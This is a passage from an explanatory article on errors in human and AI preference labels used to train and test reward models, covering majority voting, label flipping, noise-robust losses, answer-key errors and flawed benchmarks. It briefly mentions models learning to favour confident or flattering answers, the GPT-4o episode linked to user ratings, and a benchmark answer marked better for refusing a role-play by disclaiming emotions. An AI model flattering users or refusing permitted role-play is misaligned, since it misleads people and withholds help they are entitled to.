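Collecting several labels for each pair reduces random error. If three raters are each right 84 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 16 to about 7 per cent, at three times the price. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes the raters share, and it can hide legitimate differences. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, each prompt had answers labelled A, B and C. The C answers received 193 acceptances across the 107 prompts, but about 80 per cent of these would have disappeared if only the most accepted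 answer to each prompt had counted.

A cheaper approach is to use a reward model to find suspicious labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on a full set of human labels, then flipping the 20 to 25 per cent that conflicted with the model's predictions. A language model trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also reports gains from flipping the labels with the weakest support. But because the reward model is trained on the same raters' labels, it can detect labels that depart from their usual pattern but will tend to miss mistakes that are part of it.

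Software that looks for inconsistent labels has the same weakness, and it can also flag too many labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one such program to estimate that 4 per cent of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP, which is based on Reddit posts. If 48 per cent of SHP's labels were random errors, the dataset would contain almost no information, so the program probably also flags many labels that are correct but hard to predict.

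### Changing the formula

If developers know the error rate, they can correct for randomly flipped labels. If 77.2 per cent of labels favour A and the error rate is 0.16, the true share is (0.772 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.9. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds such a correction into training. In practice nobody knows the error rate, so the paper uses the value that works best on held-out data. Using a single rate for every pair is also unrealistic, since raters make more mistakes on hard pairs.

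Pan and colleagues avoid that assumption. Their method ignores a fixed share of the labels, those that conflict most with the labels of similar texts, and they report better results than with earlier methods. It still relies on the majority of raters being right. If most raters rate confident mistakes highly, the method will ignore the careful raters' labels.

Liu and colleagues found less encouraging results for reward models in use. They compared several built on the same language model, Gemma-2-27B, and on average none trained with a modified loss beat the one trained with the original loss. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

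### Labels from AI and marks from a program

AI judges can replace human raters cheaply, but Liu and colleagues found that AI filtering alone raised the average score by only 0.1. Giving the AI judges similar examples that people had already checked added about 0.9. AI judges tend to agree with one another, so their labels contain less random error, but any mistake is likely to affect the whole data set. Wu recalls that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular set of AI labels, led to the wrong preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after its release.

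Another option is to have a program mark the answers, for instance by checking a mathematical result against an answer key. The program's marks don't depend on whether an answer sounds confident or flatters the user, so this removes many of the errors that raters share. However, errors in the key can still produce wrong marks. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones, and found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were correct.

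When all the answers in the key were truly wrong, accuracy in mathematics was 8 to 10 per cent lower than with a clean key, and about the same as when the program rewarded any answer in the right format. When half of the key was wrong, several training methods meant to tolerate errors did no better than the basic method. Errors in a key are also far from random, because the program marks every attempt at a question against the same wrong answer.

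Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate.

It is unclear how much leading developers still rely on human preference labels in 2026. Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that reports on the leading models stressed the quality of their preference data but gave little or no detail about it. Zhu and Kang describe program-checked rewards as a dominant way to train models, and AI judges can also supply preference labels, so the share of feedback that comes from people may well have fallen. But human feedback still affected OpenAI's models in 2025, when users' ratings contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules often can't capture complex preferences, so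 program-checked rewards can't replace judgments of tone or tact.

### Errors in the tests of reward models

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with the labels in a benchmark. If a share e of those labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a will score (1 − 2e)a + e. With e = 0.16, a perfect reward model would score 84 per cent, and two models that are really 10 points apart would seem about 7 points apart, though still in the right order. If the label errors are systematic instead of random, a reward model that makes the same errors scores higher than one that doesn't.

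Audits have found wrong labels in well-known tests. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged the 450 most suspicious of the 8,552 pairs in HH-RLHF's test set. One AI model judged 191 of those labels wrong, and at least two of three models agreed on 118. That is 1 to 2 per cent of the test set, far below the 39 per cent that Pan and colleagues estimated for HH-RLHF, but it is a minimum because the audit didn't examine the other pairs in the same way. Capable reward models and language models disagreed with the human label on about three quarters or more of the 191 pairs, and the test counted those disagreements as errors.

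RewardBench has a different problem because its creators made some of the chat labels by marking a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). They checked the order by hand but had no separate criteria for the content. One prompt asks the AI to play a climber on the summit of Mount Everest and describe the climber's emotions. The answer marked as better begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions. In another case, a long-winded correction of a transcript introduces new errors but is still marked as better than a clean one.

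High scores on RewardBench have also become a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that as models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent, their scores on other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes didn't change.

Newer benchmarks partly avoid raters' errors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one called PPE, which has one section of 16,038 preference pairs and another of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers labelled correct or incorrect. A reward model that has learned to favour confident mistakes should do badly on the second section. That section covers only tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so it can't test how well a reward model judges tone or tact.
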